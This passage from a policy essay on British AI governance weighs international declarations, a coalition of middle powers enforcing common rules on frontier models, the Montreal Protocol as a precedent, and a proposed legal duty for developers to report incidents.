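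Both countries signed a declaration at Bletchley in 2023 about the dangers of frontier AI, but it put no duties on anyone. Burnham could probably get another like it, which would be worth having but wouldn't close any of the gaps in British law.

In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) objects that "principles are not laws". He noted that the government had refused a few weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or regulator, despite Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules. The objection is right about what the principles can do today, but it is less persuasive as a reason not to pursue them, because countries often agree on broad aims before they write binding rules. The main problem is that ministers are seeking international agreement before legislating at home, when Parliament could make companies report incidents in Britain without waiting for China to agree.

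Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic about the timing, and suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. If so, the most useful thing Britain can do in 2027 may be to have a detailed text and tested standards ready, because governments negotiating in an emergency will probably use whatever draft is available.

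### A coalition of other countries

Britain could also try to build a regime without the two AI superpowers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that the UK should help. In one version, the UK, Europe, India, Canada and Japan would enforce the same rules on any frontier model sold in their markets. This would greatly strengthen Liam Byrne's argument that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain, because the UK, the EU and the other three countries together have about 2.1 billion people and an economy somewhat larger than America's.

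A company might give up the British market to avoid a difficult rule, but it would be very reluctant to give up the markets of a whole coalition of countries. The coalition could also reduce the work of compliance by accepting a single evaluation. If a thorough test takes 80 person-weeks, five separate tests take 400, and the company has to support all five teams.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a precedent. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a strong reason to join. But the United States, a leading producer, backed the treaty from the start.

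The proposed partners also differ widely in their approach to AI. The EU has binding rules and fines, while Japan deliberately passed a law without penalties. India isn't in the network of institutes. They would all have to agree on when a model is too dangerous to sell, which British ministers haven't yet decided for Britain.

Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by restricting exports of the models, as it did in June. That threat would be serious because all five partners use American models. Market rules also couldn't keep out an open-weight model that people can download from a server abroad, though they could stop hospitals and banks from using it.

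A coalition would therefore have more influence over companies than over the American government. It could start small, with an agreed definition of an incident and a promise to share reports, but Britain could join on equal terms only if its law required developers to file them. Because ministers fear acting alone, Parliament could pass the reporting duty now and write the power to block releases so that it takes effect only when enough partners have adopted the same power.
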